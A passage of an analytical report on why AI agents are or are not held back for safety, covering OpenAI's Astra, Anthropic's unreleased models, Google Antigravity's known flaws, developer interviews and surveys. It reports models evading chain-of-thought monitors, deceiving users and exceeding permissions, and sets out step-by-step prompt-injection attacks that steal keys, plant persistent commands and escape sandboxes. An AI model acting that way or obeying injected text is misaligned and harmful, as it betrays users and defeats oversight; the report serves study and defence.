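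Besides waiting, OpenAI added safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes isolated environments for running the model's code and monitors that track the model's internal activity and actions. OpenAI estimated that the monitors added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever they tracked, a large enough expense to suggest that the monitoring was not just for appearances.

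In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported how the model performed afterwards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI ran this test without its usual cyber safeguards.)

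These improvements are large, but they don't show what the delay achieved. OpenAI compared Astra only with an older model, and did not compare its scores on August 7 and September 3, so most of the gain might have been there by August 7. Whether Astra met the policy's requirement was also a matter of judgement, since safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and no score determined whether they did.

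OpenAI released Astra even though at least one safety problem was worse than in Sol. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI did restrict Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. For developers who build on Astra, an interruption would stop the task.

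A week after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while careless ones went on. This is the racing problem from the economists' models, and it led Anthropic to change its written policy. OpenAI may have had its own reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

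### Models that stay inside

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, a model its staff used heavily for coding and agentic work. When Axios asked why, the company replied that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers other explanations, including that the model is specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release, but no public information establishes the actual reason.

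People who work at these companies have since become more worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some insiders expect a technical fix, while others want training to stop. Staff who know the models also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

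OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delayed pretraining of a recent model. Its spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

That objection is a good one, because an agent that might exceed its permissions can do so on its developer's own network, where it may have better access than any customer would give it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If so, postponing a release removes the smaller part of the danger, and the position of staff who want training to stop is at least consistent.

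Mills's sources are anonymous, and she reports what they believe about models that outsiders can't examine. The nearest thing to an outside check covers older models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The three work with METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. (Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic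 had the right to veto or redact it, and did neither.)

A safety argument that relies on a model's limited ability no longer holds when the next model is more capable. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", and said it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the companies take this seriously, they should delay more releases for misalignment in 2027 than in 2026. If they don't, either safeguards will have improved a great deal or the companies will have relaxed their standards for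 release.

### Danger to customers and danger to everyone else

| Product | Planned release | Actual release | Problem, and who named it | Solved at release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | June 18, 2024 | April 25, 2025 | Readable database of screenshots; outside researchers | Largely |
| New Siri | Spring 2025, by press accounts | Still due in January 2026 | Reliability; Apple. Prompt injection; Willison's guess | No fix for prompt injection exists |
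| Claude Mythos class | Never published | Selected organisations April 7, 2026; general release as Fable 5 June 9 | Hacking ability; Anthropic | No, filters added |
| GPT-6 Astra | Never published | From September 3, 2026, in stages | Hacking ability and unauthorised actions; OpenAI | No, safeguards added |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | None | Deceiving users and exceeding permissions; OpenAI | No |

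In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back Mythos and Astra mostly to protect people other than their customers. Prompt injection, which mostly harms customers, led to pilots and approval requests for browser agents, and at most to a reported delay of uncertain length for OpenAI's first browser agent. This pattern seems inconsistent with the economic models, which suggest that a profit-seeking company will worry less about harm to others than about harm to its own customers.

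One likely reason is the size of the possible harm. A hijacked agent can empty one person's inbox, but a model that writes exploits for well-protected systems could help criminals attack hospitals or banks that have no connection to its developer. Even if the developer bore only a small share of that harm, it might still find the expected loss too high.

A company that expects the government to order a product off the market also has a selfish reason to hold it back first. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, which then came out in stages. Officials acted over national security in both cases. No comparable order has kept an agent off the market because strangers could hijack it.

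It also makes some moral sense for a company to accept risks on behalf of informed customers that it wouldn't impose on strangers. A customer who reads a warning about prompt injection can decide to keep the agent out of her bank account, but the owners of systems that a stolen or jailbroken model might attack have no say. This justification is much weaker when few customers understand the warning.

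Written policy also affects whether a safety problem delays a release. OpenAI had defined a category for dangerous hacking ability, and its consequences for release, years before Astra reached it. Anthropic's standard for its browser extension had no numerical threshold, which made it easier to reinterpret.

But Recall mostly endangered its own users, and Microsoft's delay was more than ten times as long as Astra's 27 days. This seems to be because waiting cost Microsoft little, since the laptops went on sale in June 2024 without Recall, and because engineers could remove the main flaw if they had the time. For Astra, waiting was expensive and more time would not have removed the danger, so OpenAI stopped waiting once it judged its safeguards good enough. Danger to third parties may make a company more willing to delay a release, but the length of the delay seems to depend more on the cost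 of waiting and on what the engineers can fix. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on only five products, one of which was probably late for other reasons.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because an agent that deceives its user and exceeds its permissions endangers both the customer and other people. It is also the only product in the table that OpenAI or Anthropic abandoned. Filters can divert a request about hacking to a weaker model, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that misreports what it has done.

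These cases are all known because the company had already announced the product or chose to talk about the delay. If a company quietly drops an agent after a bad test, or never starts building it because the security team objects, there is no public record. Such cases can't be counted, even roughly, and the table is not a sample of them. The models that Mills's sources describe have no public names or planned release dates, so outsiders also can't tell which agents would be running on them by now.

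## What vendors disclose about flaws they have not fixed

Vendors sometimes document the risks they accept. They list a flaw as known, label a feature as risky, or reject a researcher's report because they don't plan to change anything. These documents can be stronger evidence than a launch date because they may show that a company knew of a weakness while it was selling the agent. But most vendors publish little about the safety of their agents, so the ones that do may not be typical.

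### Thirty agents, 240 safety fields

The AI Agent Index is mainly a study of what vendors make public. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of its 30 agents, eight of them about safety, and recorded what they could find as of December 31, 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
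|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Vendors disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper gives the number as two. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one each.

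The same vendors are fairly open about other things. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. If the blank safety fields were counted the same way, about 8% of the fields outside safety were blank, compared with 56% of the safety fields. Vendors had published capability scores for nine agents and results of internal safety tests for at most five.

Someone may have run tests even where a field is blank. The researchers read documentation, websites and papers, and opened accounts where they could, but they did not test any agents. They wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that there was nothing to find. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. A vendor might also keep its results private because they would help attackers.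 Because the researchers recorded only tests of the agent itself, a company that builds on Claude and relies on Anthropic's tests of the model could also have a blank field.

Still, the vendors had an easy chance to fill the gaps. The researchers gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company with impressive test results has good reason to mention them, so the silence is evidence that the results were unimpressive or didn't exist. The evidence is weak because busy companies often ignore emails from academics.

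Buyers of business agents often get a certificate instead, such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data. The report is useful but doesn't measure how often a stranger's email can hijack the agent. Tests of the underlying model don't show this either, because the agent's tools, memory and permissions affect what an attacker can do with it.

The Index's list of incidents is also a poor guide to which agents are safe. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. They included Claude Code, the best documented agent of all, but not Moonshot's agent, most likely because more people were looking at Claude Code.

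### Antigravity's known issues

On November 18, 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor in which AI agents write programs, run commands on the user's computer and open web pages. Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025), published two days later, quotes the editor's terms of use: "Antigravity is known to have certain security limitations". The terms listed data theft and unauthorised code execution among the risks. Users also saw a warning about data theft when they first opened the program.

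PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows how such a theft could work. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, staged the attack like this:

1. A programmer asks the agent to follow a guide she found online. The attacker has hidden instructions in it, in one-point type.
2. The instructions ask for the secret keys stored with her project. Antigravity's default settings stop the agent from opening that file with its usual reading tool, so it prints the contents with a terminal command instead.
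3. The agent adds the keys to a web address and opens the address in its browser. Antigravity's default list of permitted sites includes webhook.site, where anyone can record incoming requests, so the attacker can now read the keys.

Only the first step depends on an unsolved problem. TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google's Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) describes the second step as the agent finding a loophole, which Google could have closed by applying the ban on reading the file to terminal commands as well. Google could also have deleted webhook.site from the list in a minute.

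In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, security researcher Johann Rehberger made the same complaint about five other weaknesses. One let the agent use any connected outside tool without asking the user. He called the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes". He had reported several of the flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Google later licensed Windsurf's code for about $2.4 billion and based Antigravity on it. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team a bit off guard, which would mean that nobody weighed these flaws against the launch date.

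Google listed two known issues with Antigravity on its website for bug hunters: data theft through prompt injection, and code execution through prompt injection when the user lets the agent run commands automatically. According to *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025), Google said it was working on fixes but would not pay bounties for reports of either issue. This is sensible, because companies pay bounties to learn about unknown flaws, and Google would learn very little from another demonstration that an agent obeys hidden text.

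Google almost certainly knew of the general danger when it released the product, because lawyers rarely draft and publish new terms of use within two days. The list doesn't prove what Google knew on launch day, because Rehberger says Google began documenting the issues only after researchers started reporting them. His reports from May don't prove it either, since they went to Windsurf.

### A report that Google closed and reopened

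The known-issues list also affected how Google handled new reports. *Forced Descent* (2025), by the AI security firm Mindgard, describes a flaw the firm found within a day of Antigravity's launch. A programmer who downloads somebody else's project also downloads its rules file, and Antigravity's built-in instructions told the agent to follow such rules "WITHOUT ANY EXCEPTION". Mindgard wrote a rule that made the agent copy a file into Antigravity's settings folder. The rule took effect as soon as the user typed anything, even "hi". From then on, the attacker's commands ran every time Antigravity started, and uninstalling the program didn't remove them.

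Mindgard reported this to Google on November 19. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to the known-issues page. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On November 25 Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the page's description of data theft to include "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means". Later that day, after Mindgard had published its findings, Google told the firm that the product team would decide whether a fix was needed.

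The flaw Mindgard reported was probably prompt injection, because a stranger's text made the agent act against its user, which is what most people mean by the term. Mindgard argued that it wasn't, because the agent was following rules it was designed to trust. But Mindgard was right about the more important point, that Google could fix this particular flaw. If Google stopped the agent from writing to its own settings folder, the agent couldn't plant anything there, whatever it had read.

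A broad category such as "data exfiltration through prompt injection" can contain both a problem that nobody can solve and bugs that someone could fix but hasn't. A vendor that groups them together can use the unsolved problem to excuse leaving the bugs unfixed.

Researchers usually report an attack privately to the vendor before publishing it. PromptArmor did not do this, because Google had already said on the page that it knew about this kind of risk. A list of known issues may therefore also let attackers read about them sooner.

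### What Google repaired, and when

Google did fix some later flaws. By January 2026 Antigravity had a secure mode, which isolates the agent's commands, limits its network access and stops it from writing code outside the project's folder. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that Pillar Security, another security firm, found a way around it. One of the agent's file-search tools ran before secure mode's checks, so an attacker could plant an instruction that used the tool to run their code. Pillar reported the flaw on January 6. Google patched it 53 days later, on February 28, and paid a bounty.

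Google's rules help to explain why it treated this report differently. The known-issues page excludes code execution when the agent may run commands automatically, but invites reports when the user has switched that off. ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, still cited that rule in March 2026. In effect, Google accepted the risk for anyone who kept the default settings and treated the same outcome as a bug for people who had chosen stricter ones. (Mindgard's attack worked on the strictest settings too, so Google was not consistent about this in November.)

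The security researcher ndevtk also pointed out that Antigravity's agent could edit a project's .vscode folder, whose settings can start programs, without asking. The agent in Microsoft's VS Code, the editor on which Antigravity is built, already had a protection against this. According to a reply in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google added one in version 2.1.1, released on June 22, 2026. The agent must now ask before it touches the folder, but only when the user has turned on strict mode.

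Other reports did not lead to fixes. Google dismissed one from Lumia Security because Google's policy excludes attacks that start from the victim's own computer. Lumia Security's *The space race looking for security issues in googles antigravity* counters that malware could use the flaw to delete or encrypt files while security software detected only Antigravity's activity. In July 2026, Pillar published seven findings about four coding agents. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in theirs. Google agreed that both findings about Antigravity were valid but judged them hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Antigravity's flaws were not identical to the ones Cursor and OpenAI fixed, so Google may have been right that they were hard to exploit.

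Vendors added some protections late for no obvious technical reason. On November 9, 2026, almost a year after launch, Antigravity began asking for approval before its browser agent downloads a file, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Convenience probably explains part of this. The blogger DeepakNess quotes a version of Google's documentation in which the sandbox for terminal commands was off by default and worked only on Macs. DeepakNess welcomed the feature at first, but found it "annoying as hell" after turning it on because it repeatedly prompted for the same command. A vendor that turns such a feature on by default will lose some customers to a rival that doesn't.

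None of these repairs addresses the first step of PromptArmor's attack. Google released Antigravity before it could fix even the easy parts of the problem, but kept its Chrome agent from ordinary users until January 2026. Anthropic similarly gave developers immediate access to computer use but limited its browser extension to 1,000 subscribers. Both companies seem to expect programmers to protect themselves.

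### A label and a switch

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 13, 2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. For example, the settings page where developers give Codex internet access now shows the label and explains what could go wrong. Customers already had the labelled features, and OpenAI acknowledged that the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address their risks. The label therefore discloses risks that OpenAI had already accepted when it released those features.

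Lockdown Mode is a stricter setting for people who expect serious attackers, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services. It also limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker fools the model.

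OpenAI effectively admits that Lockdown Mode can give a firm guarantee against some kinds of data theft, but that ChatGPT can then do little as an agent. Administrators can still allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, because some companies need them, though each exception presumably weakens the guarantee. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode.

Microsoft gave a similar warning about the experimental agent features it began testing in Windows 11 in late 2025. It said that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Microsoft left these features off until an administrator turned them on. Users therefore had to do much less to protect themselves than Antigravity's users did, since anyone who ignored the warning and left the features off avoided these risks.

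### Whether anybody can act on a warning

OpenAI argues for labels on the grounds that some users will be comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves, the same argument it made for its warnings about connected apps. Google put more emphasis on repairs. According to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*, it invited outside researchers to report bugs and said it would post updates publicly while it worked on fixes. Customers can't decide whether to accept a risk if the company doesn't disclose it, and companies may disclose less if critics punish them for being candid.

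PromptArmor found it "extremely implausible" that users would behave as the warning describes, checking every action and keeping sensitive data away from the agent. Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and one of its main attractions is a screen for running several agents at once.

Careful users also have trouble protecting themselves. Rehberger hid instructions in characters that don't appear on the screen, so users couldn't have found them by reading. Mindgard found that Antigravity's chat window loaded forever if the user declined to trust a project, so users had to trust the project to use the chat. The setting that should have kept the agent out of other folders didn't work, even though it was already on the safe option. Pillar's attack succeeded under what its researcher Dan Lisichkin called "the exact configuration a security-conscious user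 would rely on".

A warning is most useful when it comes with a control that works. A company's security team that reads OpenAI's label can cut off Codex's internet access, or limit it to a few sites, and be fairly sure of the result. A programmer who reads Antigravity's warning can follow Willison's advice to give coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. That limits the loss without relying on the agent, but the programmer has to know what a test account is, and people who use an agent to sort their email have no equivalent safeguard.

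### How a warning can bring a launch forward

A warning also affects the vendor's calculation of whether to delay release. In the earlier invented example, a month's delay cost the vendor $15 million, while releasing with the flaw caused $40 million of harm in that month. A vendor that expected to bear half of the harm waited, because its $20 million share was more than the cost of the delay.

The vendor could add a clause to its terms of use that makes customers responsible for what the agent does. If courts accept the clause and the vendor's share of the harm falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it expects to pay only 12, so it launches, even though customers suffer as much harm as before.

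Suppose instead that customers read the warning and keep their most valuable accounts away from the agent, which cuts the harm to $25 million. The vendor still bears half, so it expects to pay $12.5 million, and it launches. Launching is now better for society too. Users gain $20 million a month from the agent, so a delay would cost $30 million ($10 million in the vendor's profit and $20 million in benefit to users, excluding the $5 million that would go to rivals) and prevent only $25 million in harm.

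The two launches look the same from outside because each vendor published a warning and released its agent on time. Telling them apart requires knowing whether customers changed what they did, which a vendor's own documents can't show. Evidence from Antigravity suggests that much of the effect there was of the first kind, at least in the early months, when some settings that a worried customer might have used didn't work.

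Published warnings also provide little evidence about whether safety problems delayed a release. Google's terms show that it accepted a risk, but not whether anyone at Google proposed waiting. A vendor that postponed its agent for three months before releasing it would have published the same warning.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

When a vendor calls a risk acceptable, there is usually no outside standard to check that claim against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI developers with older industries. Safety engineers commonly sort risks into those that nothing can justify, those that a company should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. In American aviation, the regulator sets the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. AI developers set their own thresholds. Some treat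 reaching one as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards and continue. Many leave no safety margin in case their tests missed something.

Those thresholds mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, so they may not cover a hijacked inbox. For prompt injection, vendors have described their targets only in general terms. OpenAI says it will remove an "Elevated Risk" label once advances in security have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. That is no more precise than Anthropic's target of "much closer to zero" for its browser agent.

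Aviation's approach would be hard to copy. Regulators can count flights and crashes, but hijackings of AI agents can go unnoticed. A rule such as "no more than one hijacking per million tasks" would therefore be difficult to enforce even if everyone agreed on it. A regulator could more easily limit how often agents are hijacked in a standard test, but it would have to keep updating the test's attacks.

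It is also unclear how to add risks together. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries by which a company may accept a new risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. To defend the launch of ChatGPT agent this way, OpenAI would have needed an attack rate for the whole product, which it did not publish. Ziosi and colleagues also list as an open question whether some risks are too severe for any improvement elsewhere to make up for them.

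## Interviews with developers about safety work and deadlines

Researchers have begun to interview developers of AI agents about how they handle risks. The developers say that safety work competes with new features and deadlines, and that they often deal with a risk by limiting what the agent can do. They say much less about launch dates, partly because the researchers didn't ask about them.

### Thirty-five developers at IBM

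Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. They built agents for customer support, IT, banking and other work. Beforehand, each developer chose the three principles, such as privacy or reliability, that most concerned them for their own product, and rated how relevant various risks were to it. The interview had three parts:

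1. The developer recalled a recent team discussion about a risk under each principle.
2. They ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they had rated as relevant, and explained the order.
3. They picked a risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then added the controls the team had used and described the trade-offs.

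The third part comes closest to addressing release decisions, because developers find it hard to be vague about the downsides of a control they have built. But the interviewer's script contains no question about launch dates. One developer said that the cybersecurity team had flagged their agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". Such a discovery might delay a product, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether it did.

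The sample probably makes the industry look more careful than it is. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on these risks, and IBM has an internal AI ethics board, which many startups lack. The interviewer also worked for IBM at the time, so some developers may have been reluctant to discuss a launch they regretted.

### What held safety work back

| Obstacle to safety work | Developers who described it (of 35) |
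|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 |
| Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Loss of agent performance | 12 |
| Business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| Extra computing cost | 6 |
| Conflicting priorities between teams | 6 |

Many developers appear in several rows. Deadlines may have mattered more than the nine mentions of time pressure suggest, because someone who never mentioned a deadline may still have had one. An engineer who spends a month building guardrails can't spend that month on features, which is a much bigger problem if the release date is fixed. One developer said the team had too few engineers and so "prioritized other functionalities first". The developers who described time pressure had put off safeguards, which is roughly the opposite of delaying a release for safety.

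Engineering costs also continue after launch, since developers have to maintain their guardrails as people invent new prompt injections.

Unclear ownership was a problem because an agent often combines parts from several teams. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team looked for a workaround. This is Anderson's incentive problem inside a single company, because the team that could fix the tool was not the team whose product was at risk.

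*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often had to fit their evaluations into a product team's schedule, which sometimes left time only for superficial checks. The review also cites six studies that found leaders push back when such work would cost money or delay a launch.

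The review covers AI in general, and much of it concerns fairness. Its finding about delays may not fully apply to agents that can be hijacked, because security teams may have more power to stop a launch than fairness teams do.

### Safer agents that do less

When IBM's developers did reduce a risk, they often made the product less of an agent. Fifteen limited its ability to adapt, for example by fixing its steps or answers in advance. Eight restricted its tools, seven had users approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals.

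One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The new version was more adaptable but less repeatable, and the team now runs the agent as a "predefined workflow". Another developer's agent could use both a confidential sales database and Google Search, but never together, so that it wouldn't send customer data to a search engine. These precautions are sensible, but they make the agents less useful. As a third developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

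Here is how a control like this can turn a postponement into a restriction. Suppose a team plans to release an agent in June that manages a company's data policies, and discovers in May that it sometimes deletes the wrong one. A complete fix may be impossible, but a box that asks the user to confirm each deletion might take only a few days to build. It removes much of the expected harm and little of the profit, so by the economists' release condition the team should add the box and launch in June. (The dates and the fault are invented, but one of IBM's developers did add a confirmation step before their agent could delete a policy.)

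The launch is then on time, and the delay affects only a later step, action without approval.

Evidence from finished products suggests that IBM's developers were describing common practice. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems that were in use in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while it worked, and 14 let users write rules for it. All 21 had at least one of these controls. None relied on software to check each action against the user's original request, though researchers had proposed this in five of the papers Wang and colleagues reviewed. (That count is probably out of date, since the automatic approval that Anthropic added to Claude in Chrome in August works in much this way.)

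Restrictions like these may protect users less than they appear to. According to Wang and colleagues, a single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them. Many products also let users write rules in ordinary English, but the agent has to interpret and obey those rules, and a hijacked agent may ignore them.

Seventeen of IBM's developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the control was another language model. One said that such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". Another called the disclaimer they had put on their agent "a crappy solution". So some apparent restrictions on agents leave risks that the developers have accepted.

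### Which risks moved up the list

In the ranking exercise, developers mostly prioritized risks to the product itself. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 considered whether people would use it, and 12 considered how bad a failure in live use would be.

However, some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody understood how to reduce it, and ranked risks with easy fixes lower. This is surprising, since a busy team might be expected to start with problems it knows how to fix. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data near the top because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways. By this reasoning, prompt injection should rank very high.

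However, developers can call a risk important without spending time on it. The developer who gave this reason was the same one whose team had "prioritized other functionalities first". Perhaps the team made an exception for data leaks, but we can't tell from the ranking alone.

Regulation influenced 11 of the 35 developers, who gave priority to risks that could lead to fines or legal trouble. Lee and colleagues mention the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its AI Act. Similarly, in Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners often cited present or future laws to win support from their managers. Clients also influenced which risks developers put first. One developer ranked the exposure of personal data highly because clients always worried about it.

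Even regulation didn't make every developer feel responsible. One whose agent answered questions about credit cards said that regulation made mistakes intolerable, but also that the agent's irreproducible results were "basically the organization's responsibility".

### Reliability first, security second

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied a wider range of companies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, of which 14 were in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 whose agents had reached production or a pilot.

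Only 29 of those 86 ranked the obstacles they faced. Eleven (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first. This category includes reliability, speed and the ability to serve more users. Five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. The others chose data and model quality, or integrating and testing the system.

Security's rank is harder to determine because the survey didn't list it as a separate option. The survey grouped defence against attacks with testing and connecting to older software, and privacy with compliance. Pan and colleagues cite the compliance category's fourth place as a sign that security and privacy are secondary concerns, but by their own definitions it is evidence only about privacy. Their interviews are better evidence about security, because teams said directly that they put quality and correctness first.

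These teams had taken security precautions. Six let their agents read information but not change anything, and three ran theirs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. One team put a layer of its own software between the agent and the company's systems. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could sometimes get around them.

Some teams also released their agents to employees first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and a colleague can step in. This postpones the release to outside customers. Pan and colleagues write that companies frequently do it to manage unresolved reliability, safety and security risks. This is the closest thing to a safety delay in any of these interview studies. They don't report how long the internal stage lasted, or how much of it was due to security. Just over half of the deployed agents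 in the survey mainly served employees, but many were probably never meant for anyone else.

Most of the agents had little independence. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams attributed these limits to difficult problems, unpredictable planning and slow responses, not to prompt injection. A limit that a team adopted for reliability can still protect against hijacking, but the team may lift it once the agent becomes reliable, even if prompt injection is still unsolved.

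All of these agents had at least reached a pilot, so the study, like the AI Agent Index, can't show how many others failed a security review.

### Experiments that stayed experiments

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about the AI tools their companies used to develop their own software. Four of the companies were holding back experimental agents that could do more than those in regular use.

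One of the four companies worked under safety regulations. It had built a group of agents that broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated the severity of each, and produced a table of requirements. The company kept this system experimental because safety-related use required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and nobody could provide them for a system whose output varied between runs. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

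The difficulty resembles prompt injection, although no attacker was involved: engineers could reduce the errors but could not guarantee that none remained. In this case, a strict requirement kept the agent out of use. The company was deciding whether to rely on its own tool and had no launch to postpone, so the case is only partly comparable to a commercial release.

Security was one of several reasons for holding agents back. Company knowledge was scattered across many sources, models performed poorly on proprietary programming languages, and confidentiality rules sometimes forced companies to use weaker models on their own machines. People also had to review what the agents produced, which became harder as the agents produced more.

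Frontegg, which sells login and access controls, asked about blocked launches, which none of the researchers above counted. In its 2025 survey of 1,000 American business leaders, *35% of Tech Companies Are Faking AI Readiness*, 44% said that security or legal teams had blocked launches of agents over safety concerns, though only 8% said this happened frequently. 16% admitted releasing an AI feature they weren't sure was safe because executives had pushed it through. In a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring tools, 64% of 260 engineers and managers at large organisations said their organisation had deployed agents faster than teams felt prepared to support (Sekuj, 2026, *New Monte Carlo Research*).

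Both companies profit when customers worry about agents, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The two results are compatible, since a company can block one agent and rush the release of another. Frontegg didn't report what happened to the blocked launches, and some may have gone ahead a week later with an added approval step.

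## Surveys of companies that buy and use agents

Surveys published in 2026 reached thousands of managers and technical staff at companies that buy agents, compared with a few dozen teams in the interview studies. When asked about delays, most respondents said that security had slowed their projects or limited what their agents could do. Very few had given up on AI, and most planned to spend more on agents.

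These are the buyers' own delays, though. If a bank takes four months to approve an agent that is already on sale, the vendor's release date doesn't change. The bank's caution can affect later release dates only by making an early launch less profitable, as in Choi's model.

### Worry, obstacles and delays

Headlines about these surveys tend to merge three claims: that companies worry about security, that security is their main obstacle, and that security concerns stopped or postponed a deployment.

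Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 92% of respondents were concerned about the security implications of agents. Three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told the accounting firm KPMG that they worried about the security and privacy risks of AI tools, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that businesses are adopting AI rapidly anyway.

A survey can identify security as the main obstacle only if it also offers respondents other obstacles to choose from. The research firm Ponemon Institute did this in its survey for the software company OpenText, *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026).

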